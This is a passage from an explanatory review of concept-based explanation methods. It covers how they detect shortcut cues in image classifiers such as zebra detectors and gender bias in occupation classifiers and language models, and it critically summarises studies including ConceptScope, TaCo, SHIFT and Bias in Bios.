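The results of Abid and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues look contradictory, but the two experiments hid different things.

| | Abid and colleagues | Adebayo and colleagues, unknown cue |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | A common concept, such as snow or a bed | A tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background |
| Was the cue on the list of concepts? | Yes, as one of 168 | No |
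| Images explained | Mistakes on images without the cue | Images without the cue |
| Sign of success | The cue is among the top three concepts | The explanation differs from a normal network's |

Both experiments suggest that a concept method can find a visible cue if the cue is on its list of concepts. Abid and colleagues add that the user needn't know which item to suspect. This is useful for photographs of animals, where a general list will probably include snow, grass and water, but much less useful for X-rays from a hospital whose tag nobody has thought to include.

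CCE also needs mistakes and their correct labels. Suppose a zebra classifier relies entirely on the savannah, and in the test set every zebra stands on savannah and every other animal stands elsewhere. The classifier makes no mistakes, so CCE has nothing to explain. CCE could be used only if the test set included an image the classifier gets wrong, such as a zebra in a stable or a horse on the savannah.

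### Can people predict a zebra classifier's answers?

The zebra study by Schrouff and colleagues, described earlier, tested whether people could predict the network's output, which is easier than finding an unknown cue. All participants saw some training images and learned that the network recognised 92% of ImageNet's zebras. Global explanations alone didn't help, but people who also had local ones were right 82% of the time, compared with 69% for people without explanations.

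Accuracy on images that the network labelled correctly was 66% without explanations and 84% with both kinds. On images whose correct label was disputed, accuracy was 65% without explanations, 72% with both kinds, and only 58% with global explanations alone. Explanations brought no clear gain on images that the network got wrong. These figures must be approximate, because overall accuracy without explanations was 69%, which is higher than in any of the three groups of images.

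Local explanations also made people agree with each other more. On a scale where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means complete agreement, their guesses scored 0.35 without explanations, 0.28 with global ones and 0.60 with both global and local ones. The researchers note that the study may have put global explanations at a disadvantage, because it used many unusual images and asked about each one separately.

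Participants may have improved partly because the scores hinted at the answer. ICS depends on the "zebra" probability, so a participant who sees only scores close to zero can guess "not zebra" without understanding why. For a cross between a donkey and a zebra, for example, all six concepts scored zero, and the network did not output "zebra".

The study therefore supports local concept scores for predicting a network's output, at least on images the network handles well. It provides little evidence that the scores can reveal an unsuspected reason, because the researchers had already chosen savannah as one of the six concepts and had not planted a cue for people to discover.

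### Do real zebra classifiers rely on the savannah?

In the Inception network that Schrouff and colleagues examined, grassy backgrounds mattered less than stripes for predicting zebras. The network could have learned to use the background, since most ImageNet zebras appeared in natural surroundings. But the researchers measured the background's influence with a concept activation vector (CAV) and did not test images of zebras in other settings.

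Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result in *ConceptExplainer* with GoogleNet, another ImageNet network. Their software finds concepts with ACE and ranks them by TCAV score. The three most influential zebra concepts were all stripe patterns, while desert and grassland ranked lower.

They also describe a photograph of very small zebras that the network labelled "llama". Grass and sky were the main concepts it found there. If grassland alone were enough for "zebra", the network should have labelled this photograph correctly. But this example comes from a demonstration of the software with an imaginary user. The TCAV ranking also doesn't show how much grassland contributed.

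Backgrounds appeared more important in *MACE*, where Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020) explained a VGG16 network that they had fine-tuned to recognise ten kinds of animal. For most of the images they displayed, the background was highly relevant to the predicted class. This was a general observation about the ten animals, not a measurement for zebras. In their zebra examples, the background raised the score of a different animal with similar surroundings, and the zebra's stripes raised the score for "tiger".

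MACE trains a small extra network to find up to ten concepts per class. It gives each concept a relevance r, and learns to imitate the original network's probability for the class:

probability ≈ σ(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀)

A high relevance for the background therefore shows that the imitation uses it. To test whether the original network also used the regions that MACE had marked, Kumar and colleagues removed them all. The predicted class's probability fell further than when they removed regions chosen by several heat-map methods. But removing one concept, such as an animal's ears, hardly changed the probability, because the network could use the others. The test doesn't show how much the background alone mattered.

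The number of classes may explain some of the disagreement. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include many animals that live in grassland, so a savannah background isn't enough to identify one of them. When a network has only ten animals to choose from, the background may be a much better clue. The studies also used different networks and different measures of importance, so we can't tell from their results which of these differences mattered.

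The network that recognises zebras only by the savannah is therefore a hypothetical example. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that grassland contributes to the "zebra" score in at least one real network, and that stripes usually matter more. None of these studies tested a network on images of zebras in stables, or measured how often it labels empty savannah "zebra". The experiments with birds and camera traps are better evidence that backgrounds cause errors.

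### Searching the training data automatically

Searching the training images for possible shortcuts avoids the need for mistakes. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) does this without a list of concepts. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for ImageNet. Each small patch of an image has its own activations, so the autoencoder's features also show roughly where a concept appears. A language model, GPT-4o, describes each feature from the images that activate it most strongly, but the search doesn't use these descriptions.

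For each class, ConceptScope first separates "target" concepts, which identify the object, from "context" concepts such as its surroundings. It covers the concept's region, then keeps only that region, and records how well each version matches the class name according to CLIP:

necessity = average of (match for whole image / match without the concept)

sufficiency = average of (match for the concept alone / match for whole image)

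The alignment score is the mean of a concept's necessity and sufficiency. In an invented example, a zebra photograph has a match of 0.30. Covering the stripes lowers the match to 0.20, and the stripes alone give 0.27, so their necessity is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, their sufficiency is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9 and their alignment score is 1.2. The match is 0.28 without the savannah and 0.15 for the savannah alone, so the savannah's score is about 0.79. A concept counts as a target if its score is far enough above the class's average, so the stripes would probably count as a target and the savannah as context.

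Next, ConceptScope averages how strongly each context concept appears in the class's images. It labels a concept "bias" if its average is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of leatherback sea turtle images show a beach and only 15% show the turtle underwater. A network trained on these images could learn to use sand as a sign of a turtle.

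Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope's search on datasets with known false cues. For each cue, the method picked the ten test images in which the suspected concept was strongest, and the researchers counted how many contained the cue. ConceptScope scored 100% on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, but so did two earlier methods. On NICO++, which has a wider range of objects and settings, it scored 73% to 74%, depending on how closely the cue matched the class in training. The best earlier method scored 60% to 67%.

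The earlier methods train a classifier and search for groups of images that it misclassifies. They can miss a link between birds and the ocean if the test set has no birds away from the ocean. ConceptScope can still find the link in the training images, so it complements CCE.

It also found patterns in ImageNet and SUN397, a collection of scenes, that the datasets' labels don't record. Necklaces often appeared on mannequins, pictures of bridegrooms often showed East Asian cultural settings, and ice rinks were linked with New York City. Across the datasets examined, the average class had 2.45 "bias" concepts. The cut-off for "bias" is relative to the other context concepts in the class, so a concept above it isn't necessarily harmful. A person has to decide whether a necklace on a mannequin is a problem or just a normal way to display one.

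Finding a pattern in the data also doesn't show that a particular network uses it. Choi and Lim examined this indirectly by dividing ImageNet's test images into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, and measuring the accuracy of 34 trained networks on each group. Accuracy was highest when both were strong, lower when only the target concepts were strong, lower still when only the bias concepts were strong, and lowest when both were weak.

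This order suggests that familiar surroundings help but the object's own features usually matter more. Images with an unusual background may be difficult for other reasons, such as poor light or a partly hidden animal, so the order doesn't prove this.

The search can find only what CLIP and the autoencoder represent well. Choi and Lim measured this with the F₁ score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. The best features scored 0.83 for objects and 0.78 for backgrounds, but only 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for facial emotions. The method's outlines are also coarse, especially around small objects. A mistake in an outline can affect the alignment score, for example if the method covers part of the zebra along with the grass.

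CLIP's associations also cause errors, as its scores for hidden bird parts showed. If CLIP associates savannah strongly enough with the word "zebra", ConceptScope could treat savannah as a target and never report it as a possible shortcut.

For medical images, Choi and Lim recommend training the autoencoder on images from the same field and, if necessary, replacing CLIP. The autoencoder would then be more likely to learn a feature for a hospital tag. Someone would still have to notice that the tag appears mainly with one diagnosis and test whether the network uses the tag.

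## How do concept explanations work on text, and do they show when gender drives an occupation prediction?

A concept in text, such as gender in a biography, can appear in many wordings, whereas a hospital tag looks much the same on every X-ray. A list of important words therefore still has to be grouped into concepts. If an explanation of the label "surgeon" lists "he", "fraternity", "hospital" and "residency", someone has to recognize that the first two convey gender and the last two convey medicine.

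Some words are harder to sort because they are associated with gender only through occupation. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 biographies of nurses, 900 of them about women, and 1,000 biographies of surgeons, 150 of them about women. The word "ward" appears in 40% of the nurses' biographies and 4% of the surgeons', equally often for men and women within each occupation. Of the 440 biographies with "ward", 366 (83%) are about women, compared with about 53% of the whole collection. A classifier trained to predict gender would therefore treat "ward" as a sign of a woman, although it doesn't help predict gender within either occupation. An occupation classifier can fairly use it as evidence of nursing.

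If biographies of female surgeons mention wards more often than those of male surgeons, a classifier that treats "ward" as evidence of nursing will mislabel more of the women than the men as nurses, even if it has no other information about gender. "Ward" can therefore indicate the job, gender, or both, depending on how people write about men and women in the same job.

### 397,340 biographies

All the biography experiments described here use the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). It contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers searched for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406. The first sentence of each biography states the occupation,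 so the classifier receives only the rest of the text. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, which limits the data to two genders.

To measure bias, they used the true-positive rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. They calculated this separately for women and men:

gap = true-positive rate for women − true-positive rate for men

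They trained three classifiers, ranging from a simple one that checks which words are present to a neural network that reads the words in order. For all three, the more women an occupation had, the better the classifier recognised its women compared with its men. The correlation between this gap and the share of women was 0.82 to 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr". The gaps became smaller and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the correlation was still 0.71 to 0.74. They compare this with orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal gender, so organisers also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off.

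### Ninety men and seventy-two women

In a hypothetical test, the classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 male surgeons and 72 of 100 female surgeons, a gap of 18 percentage points. Because the groups are small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 29 points.

A gap like this can worsen an existing imbalance. If a recruiter's database has 800 male and 200 female surgeons, the same classifier correctly identifies 720 of the men and 144 of the women. Women make up 20% of the surgeons but only 16.7% of those the recruiter sees. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the imbalance grows whenever the less common gender has the lower true-positive rate.

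The classifier may miss more women because it reacts to the word "she", or because the women's biographies contain less about surgery. The gap alone doesn't distinguish these causes, but counterfactual pairs can help. Suppose that changing only "he" to "she" and "his" to "her" in the men's biographies reduces the number of men the classifier recognises from 90 to 80 out of 100. At least ten of its correct answers then depended on the gendered words. The number could be higher, because the edit might make 13 correct answers wrong and three wrong answers correct.

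Even after the edit, the classifier recognises eight more of the men's biographies than of the women's. The gap could come from other differences in the text, such as more mentions of wards in the women's biographies, from signs of gender that the edit missed, such as "fraternity", or from chance. Measuring how many women the classifier missed because of gendered words would also require changing "she" to "he" in their biographies, and that may have a larger or smaller effect than the edit to the men's.

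Editing pronouns is a good way to test their effect on a prediction, but it covers only the words someone thought to change. A method that finds concepts in the activations could, in principle, also detect gender expressed in other ways.

### Finding concepts in reviews

COCKATIEL adapts CRAFT, the image method described earlier, to text. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, explain a finished classifier in four steps:

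1. Collect texts to which the classifier gives the same label, and use them whole or divide them into sentences or clauses. The researchers consider one or two words too short to convey a clear idea.
2. Record the activations of each excerpt at the last layer before the output and factorise them, which gives a set of concepts and the amount of each concept in each excerpt.
3. Measure how much each concept affects the class score, using the same Sobol indices as CRAFT.
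4. Mask each word in turn and record how much the amount of the concept falls.

The influence of a word on a concept is

influence = amount in the full sentence − amount without the word

Suppose the sentence "She was head nurse on the maternity ward" contains 2.0 units of some concept. Removing "She" lowers the amount to 0.7, and removing "ward" lowers it to 1.8. The influence of "She" is then 1.3 and that of "ward" is 0.2, so a person reading the highlighted sentence would probably name the concept "female" rather than "nursing". Masking single words has the same weakness as removing single concepts. If a sentence contains both "she" and "her", deleting either may change little because the other still indicates the concept.

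The method requires activations that are never negative, so the researchers added a step to their language models that replaces negative numbers with zero. They tested the method on reviews rather than biographies. One classifier predicted whether a beer's overall rating was above 3 out of 5. In 994 other reviews, people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, taste and palate (the feel of the beer in the mouth), but the classifier never received these marks.

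With 20 concepts, COCKATIEL's best match for each of the four aspects had an average F₁ score of 47%, compared with 41% for the best earlier method. This suggests that the classifier had learned something like these aspects without labels for them. But the researchers chose the best-matching concepts using the same annotated reviews, which inflates the scores, and the matches were imprecise. The best match for taste covered 73% of the words people had marked, but nearly two thirds of the words it highlighted were outside the marked passages.

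Jourdan and colleagues found that a film review classifier's score fell faster when they removed concepts from the activations in order of importance than when they removed them in random order. The ranking therefore reflects, at least to some extent, what the classifier uses. The concepts' names are less certain, because the researchers chose names such as "boring/stupid movie" by reading the highlighted words, and they acknowledge that someone else might have chosen different ones.

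### Predicting the classifier's answers

Jourdan and colleagues left for later a test of whether the explanations help people predict what the classifier will do. Schrouff and colleagues had run such a test about zebras with human participants, but repeating it for every method is slow and expensive. In 2025, Poché and colleagues proposed ConSim, which replaces the participants with a language model. The language model receives a concept explanation of a classifier and predicts the classifier's answers to new texts. More accurate predictions suggest a more informative explanation.

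Such a test needs a comparison without explanations, because a capable language model can do the classifier's task itself. For example, one of the occupation classifiers described below is right 86.4% of the time. A language model that always knew the correct occupation would match at least 86.4% of the classifier's answers without any explanation. Explanations could increase the matches only among the other 13.6%, where the classifier is wrong.

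The language model may also share the classifier's bias. If it tends to guess "nurse" for women, it could predict a biased classifier's mistakes even if the explanation never mentioned gender. Asking the language model to predict the classifier's answers to both halves of a counterfactual pair would be more informative, because an explanation that reveals a reliance on gender should help it predict when "surgeon" changes to "nurse".

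### Separating gender from occupation

Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to gender in *TaCo* (Targeted Concept Erasure). They train a language model to predict occupations from the biographies, then factorise its final activations into 20 concepts, this time for all 28 occupations together. They mainly use singular value decomposition, which allows negative numbers and gives directions at right angles to one another, so removing one direction leaves the others unchanged.

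Next, the researchers train a second classifier to predict gender from the same activations. Each concept gets two importance scores, one for occupation and one for gender. COCKATIEL's masking step shows which words activate each concept. They remove the concepts with the highest ratio of gender importance to occupation importance and train a new occupation classifier on what is left.

The table gives the scores for three concepts from each of two language models. The numbers refer to the order of removal, and the DistilBERT scores come from a version with 18 concepts instead of 20.

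| Model | Concept | Importance for gender | Importance for occupation | Ratio | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1 | 36.5% | 6.6% | 5.5 | "he" and "she", but also nurses and surgeons |
| DistilBERT | 10 | 12.4% | 13.6% | 0.9 | occupations with a gender imbalance, and some others |
| DistilBERT | 18 | 16.6% | 37.5% | 0.4 | common occupations, mainly professor and physician |
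| RoBERTa | 1 | 32% | 5% | 6.4 | "she", "his" and similar words |
| RoBERTa | 8 | 16% | 12% | 1.3 | dietitians, software engineers, models and chiropractors |
| RoBERTa | 19 | 12% | 33% | 0.4 | professors |

In both models, the first concept matters mostly for gender and the last mostly for occupation. The separation is cleaner in RoBERTa. In DistilBERT, even the concept with the most obvious gender words contains information about nurses and surgeons, and concept 18 is more important for gender than concept 10.

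### What changes when the concepts are gone

Jourdan's doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (2024), gives detailed results for RoBERTa. The table also includes a model trained on biographies that have no explicit gender words and use "Sam" in place of every first name.

| Version of RoBERTa | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for occupation |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 concepts | 96% | 86.4% |
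| One concept removed | 82.3% | 86.3% |
| Four concepts removed | 79.4% | 86.3% |
| Trained without gender words | 79.8% | 86.0% |

Removing a single concept therefore made gender much harder to predict. Occupation accuracy stayed about the same until the researchers had removed 13 concepts. DistilBERT showed the same pattern. A third model, DeBERTa, already had little information about gender in its final activations, so there was less to remove.

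No method could lower the accuracy of predicting gender to 50% without losing information about occupation, because guessing the more common gender in each person's occupation is right 62% of the time. Removing four concepts lowers the accuracy from 96% about halfway to this limit. Gender can still be predicted considerably more accurately from the remaining activations than from occupation alone.

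Jourdan and colleagues argue that no classifier can recover the information TaCo erases, because TaCo deletes it instead of hiding it. This is true of the deleted directions, but the remaining directions may contain much of the same information. With one concept removed, a classifier could still identify gender 82.3% of the time, so much of the gender information remained.

The comparison with other erasure methods is better evidence for TaCo. Methods such as LEACE and RLACE hide gender very well from linear classifiers, but a small neural network can often recover it. For example, two activations might have the same sign for every woman and opposite signs for every man. No straight line separates the two groups, but a classifier that multiplies the two activations can separate them perfectly. TaCo made gender harder for non-linear classifiers to predict than LEACE and RLACE did, with little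 loss of accuracy on occupation.

In the 2023 comparison, principal component analysis removed gender slightly better than the closely related singular value decomposition. But when the researchers used COCKATIEL to examine the concepts that principal component analysis produced, they found no coherent meaning. A developer who wants to understand what was removed from the model would have to accept slightly weaker erasure.

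### Does less encoded gender mean a fairer classifier?

TaCo's main measure is how well a classifier can predict gender from the activations. This shows how much information about gender the activations encode, not how the occupation classifier uses it. If the activations held no such information, no prediction could depend on gender, but here they still hold a lot. Neither accuracy figure measures the gap in true-positive rates for surgeons or any other occupation.

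The importance scores have a similar limitation. The gender score comes from the second classifier, which only predicts gender. That classifier depends heavily on RoBERTa's concept 1, which has an importance of 32%. But the occupation classifier is the one that might treat people unfairly, and there the concept's importance was only 5%. This could mean that gendered words rarely matter for occupation, or that they matter a great deal for a few occupations and very little for the rest.

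Overall accuracy can't settle this either. The test set has about 88,000 biographies, so a fall from 86.4% to 86.3% is a net loss of about 88 correct answers. The classifier might newly mislabel just 88 people, or thousands of answers might have changed in each direction and almost cancelled out, with most of the gains going to women in one occupation and most of the losses to men in another.

An easy check would be to calculate the gap in true-positive rates between men and women for each occupation, before and after removing the concept. Counterfactual pairs would also show whether changing "he" to "she" still affects the new classifier's predictions. The size of the change in gender prediction might not indicate the size of the effect on female surgeons.

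### The concept that serves both

RoBERTa's concept 8 and DistilBERT's concept 10 are the hardest to judge, because each matters about as much for gender as for occupation. RoBERTa's concept 8 responds to dietitians, 92.8% of whom are women in this dataset, and to software engineers, 16.2% of whom are women. Gender can be guessed fairly well from either occupation, so a concept that recognises these occupations should also have high importance for gender.

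If a concept contains information about both gender and occupation, keeping it leaves gender predictable, but removing it may discard good evidence about someone's job. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a clear separation between the two. In the worst case, every concept would contain information about both.

As with "ward", it helps to compare men and women in the same occupation. If male and female dietitians have the same amount of the concept on average, the concept probably reflects only the profession's gender imbalance. If female surgeons have more of it than male surgeons, and it lowers the "surgeon" score, it may be one reason the classifier misses more women. A single importance score for gender across all occupations mixes these two cases.

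A map of DistilBERT's activations gives some evidence of the second kind. Jourdan made it with UMAP, which plots long lists of numbers in two dimensions and is designed to keep similar ones close together. Most biographies formed clusters by occupation, but the physicians formed two clusters, one of men and one of women. The attorneys' cluster was also clearly divided by gender. The model therefore encodes gender even among people with the same job. The map doesn't show whether the model is more likely to get the women's occupations wrong.

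### Switching off features by hand

TaCo needs gender labels for the people in its training data. SHIFT, which Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead relies on a person's judgement of what each feature means. They also used Bias in Bios, but only nurses and professors. In the training data, every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man, so a classifier could score perfectly on that data by detecting either profession or gender.

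SHIFT breaks the classifier's decision down into sparse autoencoder features. The researchers estimate which features contribute most to the output and read texts in which each feature is active. They then switch off the features that seem irrelevant to the profession. They can make this correction without biographies of male nurses or female professors, which they need only to check whether it worked.

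Interpreting the features is the weak point. A feature that is active for "she" is easy to reject and one for "published research" is easy to keep, but a feature for maternity care is much harder to judge. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) includes instructions for scoring how closely a feature relates to a concept, from 0 to 4. A feature gets a 4 if most of the example texts, and most of the words it makes the model more likely to produce, clearly relate to the concept. It gets a 0 if none of the examples relates to the concept even distantly.

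Under the instructions, each concept gets a separate score, so a maternity feature could score highly for both nursing and gender. Separate scores describe a mixed feature more accurately than a single name does, but someone still has to decide whether to switch it off. The scores also depend on a sample of texts. A feature that seems to represent "nurse" in that sample might respond mainly to women in other texts, like the neuron described earlier that could stand for either "doctor" or "male".

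Chanin's audit, described earlier, found that a popular test that automates this kind of correction gives unreliable scores. This makes it harder to know which autoencoder to use, though it isn't evidence against the choices a careful person makes.

### A small improvement for physicians

Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, checked whether removing a concept made predictions fairer, though their main aim was to explain why a classifier is unsure of some answers. They ran a BERT occupation classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off to estimate its uncertainty about each biography. They then split the biographies into certain and uncertain groups, factorised each group's activations into concepts, and ranked the concepts by their effect on whether a biography counted as uncertain.

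Among the uncertain biographies that the classifier labelled "physician", the most important concept responded to female pronouns, but also to words such as "co-founder" and "sleep medicine specialist". Its correlation with gender was 0.3, the highest of any concept examined. Gender therefore accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the concept, which makes it a mixed concept by that measure.

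When the researchers removed it, some predictions changed, particularly for professors and chiropractors whom the classifier had wrongly labelled "physician". Removing it also improved the classifier's equalized odds score by 0.0027. Equalized odds requires the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate (the share of people in other occupations who wrongly get the label) to be the same for both genders.

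The improvement was small, but the change affected only one of 28 occupations. Roberts and colleagues calculated that correcting every false "physician" label would have improved the score by 0.0069, so removing one concept achieved about 39% of the possible improvement.

The result is encouraging but is weak evidence that gender caused the errors. The concept also contained information about medicine and business, and removing that information could have corrected the same labels. Removing another concept of similar importance would show how much the score changes when gender isn't involved. Swapping the pronouns in the affected biographies would be a more direct test. If the model still labeled the professors "physician" after the swap, their pronouns could not have caused the mistake.

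### First names in large language models

The classifiers discussed so far learned occupations from labelled biographies. A large language model can predict occupations from a prompt, without that training. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, tested whether four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer differently depending on a person's first name.

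They first looked for a gender direction in each model's activations. They took nine pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", averaged each word's activations over 6,000 sentences, and found the main direction in which the pairs differed. A name's position along this direction measures how feminine or masculine the model represents it to be.

To check the direction, they used 470 first names whose gender balance they knew from American records. In Llama, a simple classifier given only each name's value along this direction told mostly female names from mostly male ones 75% of the time, about the same as with the full activations. In Mistral, the single value was clearly less accurate than the full activations, at 68% compared with 74%.

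A name's position along this direction also depends on the rest of the sentence. The same name became more feminine after the word "nurse" and more masculine after "comedian". Names common for both men and women generally shifted more than strongly gendered ones. The position therefore reflects the occupation as well as the name, even though the researchers built the direction from pairs of words such as "she" and "he".

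For their main experiment, An and colleagues took 270 biographies for each of the 28 occupations, half about women and half about men. After removing the names and pronouns, they inserted each of the 470 names into every biography, which produced more than 3.5 million prompts for each model. Every name appeared in the same texts, so differences in how people write about men and women could not explain the results.

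As the name in a biography became more feminine, Llama recognised pastors less often (correlation −0.55) and dietitians more often (0.68). For one biography of a pastor who had written religious books for sports fans, Llama answered "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan but "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Margarete. For a dietitian's biography, its answer changed to "personal trainer" when the name was Duc or Hunter. The researchers chose these two biographies as illustrations, but the correlations cover all 270 biographies for each occupation.

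This is strong evidence that names affect the answers, and that the effect often follows gender. The correlations measure how consistently recognition changes with the name's femininity, not how large the change is, so a correlation of 0.68 could go with a gap of one percentage point or 30. All four models have at most about eight billion parameters, so the pattern could be weaker or stronger in larger ones.

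The researchers then asked whether the internal gender direction could have revealed the same bias. For each occupation, they measured how closely a name's position along the direction was associated with the probability the model gave to the correct occupation. Across the 28 occupations, this measure correlated with the bias found by swapping names at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral.

The internal measure is therefore informative, but it missed some of the bias for nurses and journalists, and sometimes indicated bias for physicians and accountants where the name swaps had found none. An auditor who relied on it could have approved biased predictions about nurses and spent time trying to correct unbiased ones about accountants.

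## How far apart are concept explanations and bias detection in language models?

An and colleagues looked for gender bias in language models' activations as well as in their answers. Bias tests usually examine only the answers. They show that a model treats groups differently but seldom identify the concept behind a biased answer, even though developers of explanation methods often cite fairness as an aim.

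### How researchers usually measure bias

Association tests compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or texts in a language model. For example, a researcher might compare the embedding of "nurse" with those of "she" and "woman", and then with those of "he" and "man". If the average cosine similarity is 0.60 for the female words and 0.45 for the male ones, the difference of 0.15 is the association of "nurse" with women.

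Other tests use paired sentences, such as the invented pair "She was too emotional to lead the team" and "He was too emotional to lead the team". In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used two collections of this type, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, to test several language models. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence a higher probability than its counterpart, so the ideal is 50%. StereoSet also contains unrelated sentences, to check that the model still gives higher probability to sentences that make sense.

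BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain enough information to choose between two people. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) discusses an adapted example in which a rich man and a low-income man help with a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The question is who is generally incompetent, and the options are the rich man, the low-income man and "undetermined". A model that often chose the low-income man would seem to be following a stereotype.

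Researchers also compare error rates between groups, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with true-positive rates. If a hate-speech filter flags 20 of 100 harmless comments that mention Muslims and 8 of 100 that mention Christians, the gap in false-positive rates is 12 percentage points.

That gap has more than one possible cause. The filter might react to the word "Muslim", or the comments about Muslims might mention violence more often because they discuss news reports. Paired sentences that differ only in "she" and "he" narrow down the causes, but they don't show what the model associates with "she" or whether the association would affect a hiring decision. An association test examines the model's internals, but it measures only what the embeddings encode. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation between association scores and bias in the tasks people use the models for.

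Bias tests can also give different results for the same model. Lan and colleagues found almost no bias in Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on BBQ's ambiguous gender questions, where it scored 0.14 (the ideal is 0). But the model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 57.5% of the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs and 67.5% of the cases in StereoSet.

Researchers often don't say what they mean by bias either. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers from ten years of research and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. Gender was a subject in 151 papers, and 37 examined its link with occupation.

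### A search that found three papers

Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) measured the overlap between the two fields in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*. They listed prominent explanation methods for text, including a version of TCAV, and searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology, for papers that cited any of these methods and contained "fair", "fairness" or "bias". They excluded papers that used "bias" in an unrelated technical sense.

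Many of the remaining papers mentioned social bias only as a reason for doing the research. Three used an explanation method to investigate it:

- Mosca and colleagues showed that giving a hate-speech model information about users reduced some biases but introduced others.
- Wich and colleagues explained two example texts to illustrate a hate-speech model's political bias.
- Aksenov and colleagues combined a model's attention scores, which indicate how much weight it gives each word, to find the words that most strongly indicated political bias in German news.

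All three used feature attribution, and only Aksenov and colleagues went beyond a few examples. Balkır and colleagues added four studies that the search had missed, including one of their own. Most of these also concerned hate speech, and none tested a concept such as gender or sentiment in a model's activations.

The search covered only one archive, so it probably missed some relevant work. The researchers also counted only explanation methods that their inventors had presented as such, which excluded probes, although other researchers had used them to study gender. The count is therefore better evidence that the two communities rarely used each other's tools than that they had no ideas in common.

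There doesn't seem to be a newer count. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) still described most research on the subject as qualitative or limited to a few methods.

### Which obstacles do concept methods remove?

Balkır and colleagues attribute the small number of studies partly to the limits of local explanations. Someone who looks for bias with heat maps has to choose which texts to explain, and so already needs some idea of what might be wrong. TCAV scores a whole set of texts, but a person has to choose the concept, so dialect, for example, goes untested unless someone thinks of it. Methods that discover concepts, such as COCKATIEL, reduce this problem, although they can miss a concept that is rare or spread over several patterns.

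Concept methods help more with generalising from single cases. A heat map that highlights "he" in one surgeon's biography doesn't show whether the same thing happens in a thousand others. A concept score can cover all of them, including those that indicate gender without a pronoun. Balkır and colleagues suggest high-level concepts as one solution.

People may also not recognise a bias when they see it. Balkır and colleagues give the example of a filter that wrongly flags African American English because its speakers sometimes use reclaimed slurs, insults that a group has adopted for its own use. A heat map that highlights the slur seems to give a good reason for flagging the text, and an explanation that lists the concept "slurs" would be just as convincing. Testing the concept "slurs used between friends" would reveal more, but only someone familiar with this usage would think of it, and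 concept methods don't supply that knowledge. In the study of dog classifiers by Adebayo and colleagues, people rejected the faulty classifier only when they had both TCAV scores and a warning about false cues.

Developers can also manipulate explanations to hide a model's use of gender or race, which researchers call fairwashing. Such manipulation has worked on several types of feature attribution. Concept scores are vulnerable too, as Brown and Kvinge showed with their altered pictures. Balkır and colleagues want methods that are mathematically proven to resist particular kinds of manipulation. They also suggest reporting how uncertain an explanation is, but warn that deep networks tend to be overconfident.

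Some biases have no cue in the text. Differential privacy, a training technique that protects people in the training data, reduces accuracy more for underrepresented groups. No word or concept in a particular sentence causes this, so comparing error rates across groups is a much better way to find it than heat maps or concept scores.

### Fair results and fair reasons

Balkır and colleagues also point out that fairness means different things in the two fields. Most measures of bias concern outcome fairness, which depends only on the results for different groups or individuals. Explanations are more relevant to procedural fairness, which depends on how the model reaches its decisions. For a system that sorts CVs, outcome fairness might mean accepting equal shares of men and women, while procedural fairness might mean relying on skills and ignoring names and pronouns. The distinction resembles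 the one between disparate impact and disparate treatment in anti-discrimination law.

A system can ignore gender and still accept men and women at different rates, or use gender to make the rates equal. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified for a job, and 10 of the men and 30 of the women have a gap in their employment. A system that ignores gender but rejects everyone with a gap accepts 90 men and 70 women. Another system infers gender from the applicants' names and adjusts its threshold for each gender until it accepts 80 men and 80 women. An explanation that tests only for gender would detect its use in the second system but miss the unequal acceptance rates in the first.

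Checking only whether a model uses names or pronouns encourages "fairness through unawareness", the much-criticised idea that a decision is fair if it ignores gender or race. Wang and colleagues trained a BERT model to detect hate speech, adding copies of the training comments with the words for racial groups swapped. Swapping these words in new comments then changed the model's predicted probability by an average of 0.50 percentage points, compared with 3.17 for the ordinary model. But the gap between the shares of hateful comments missed about Black people and about white people was larger for the new model, at 18.5 percentage points instead of 10.0.

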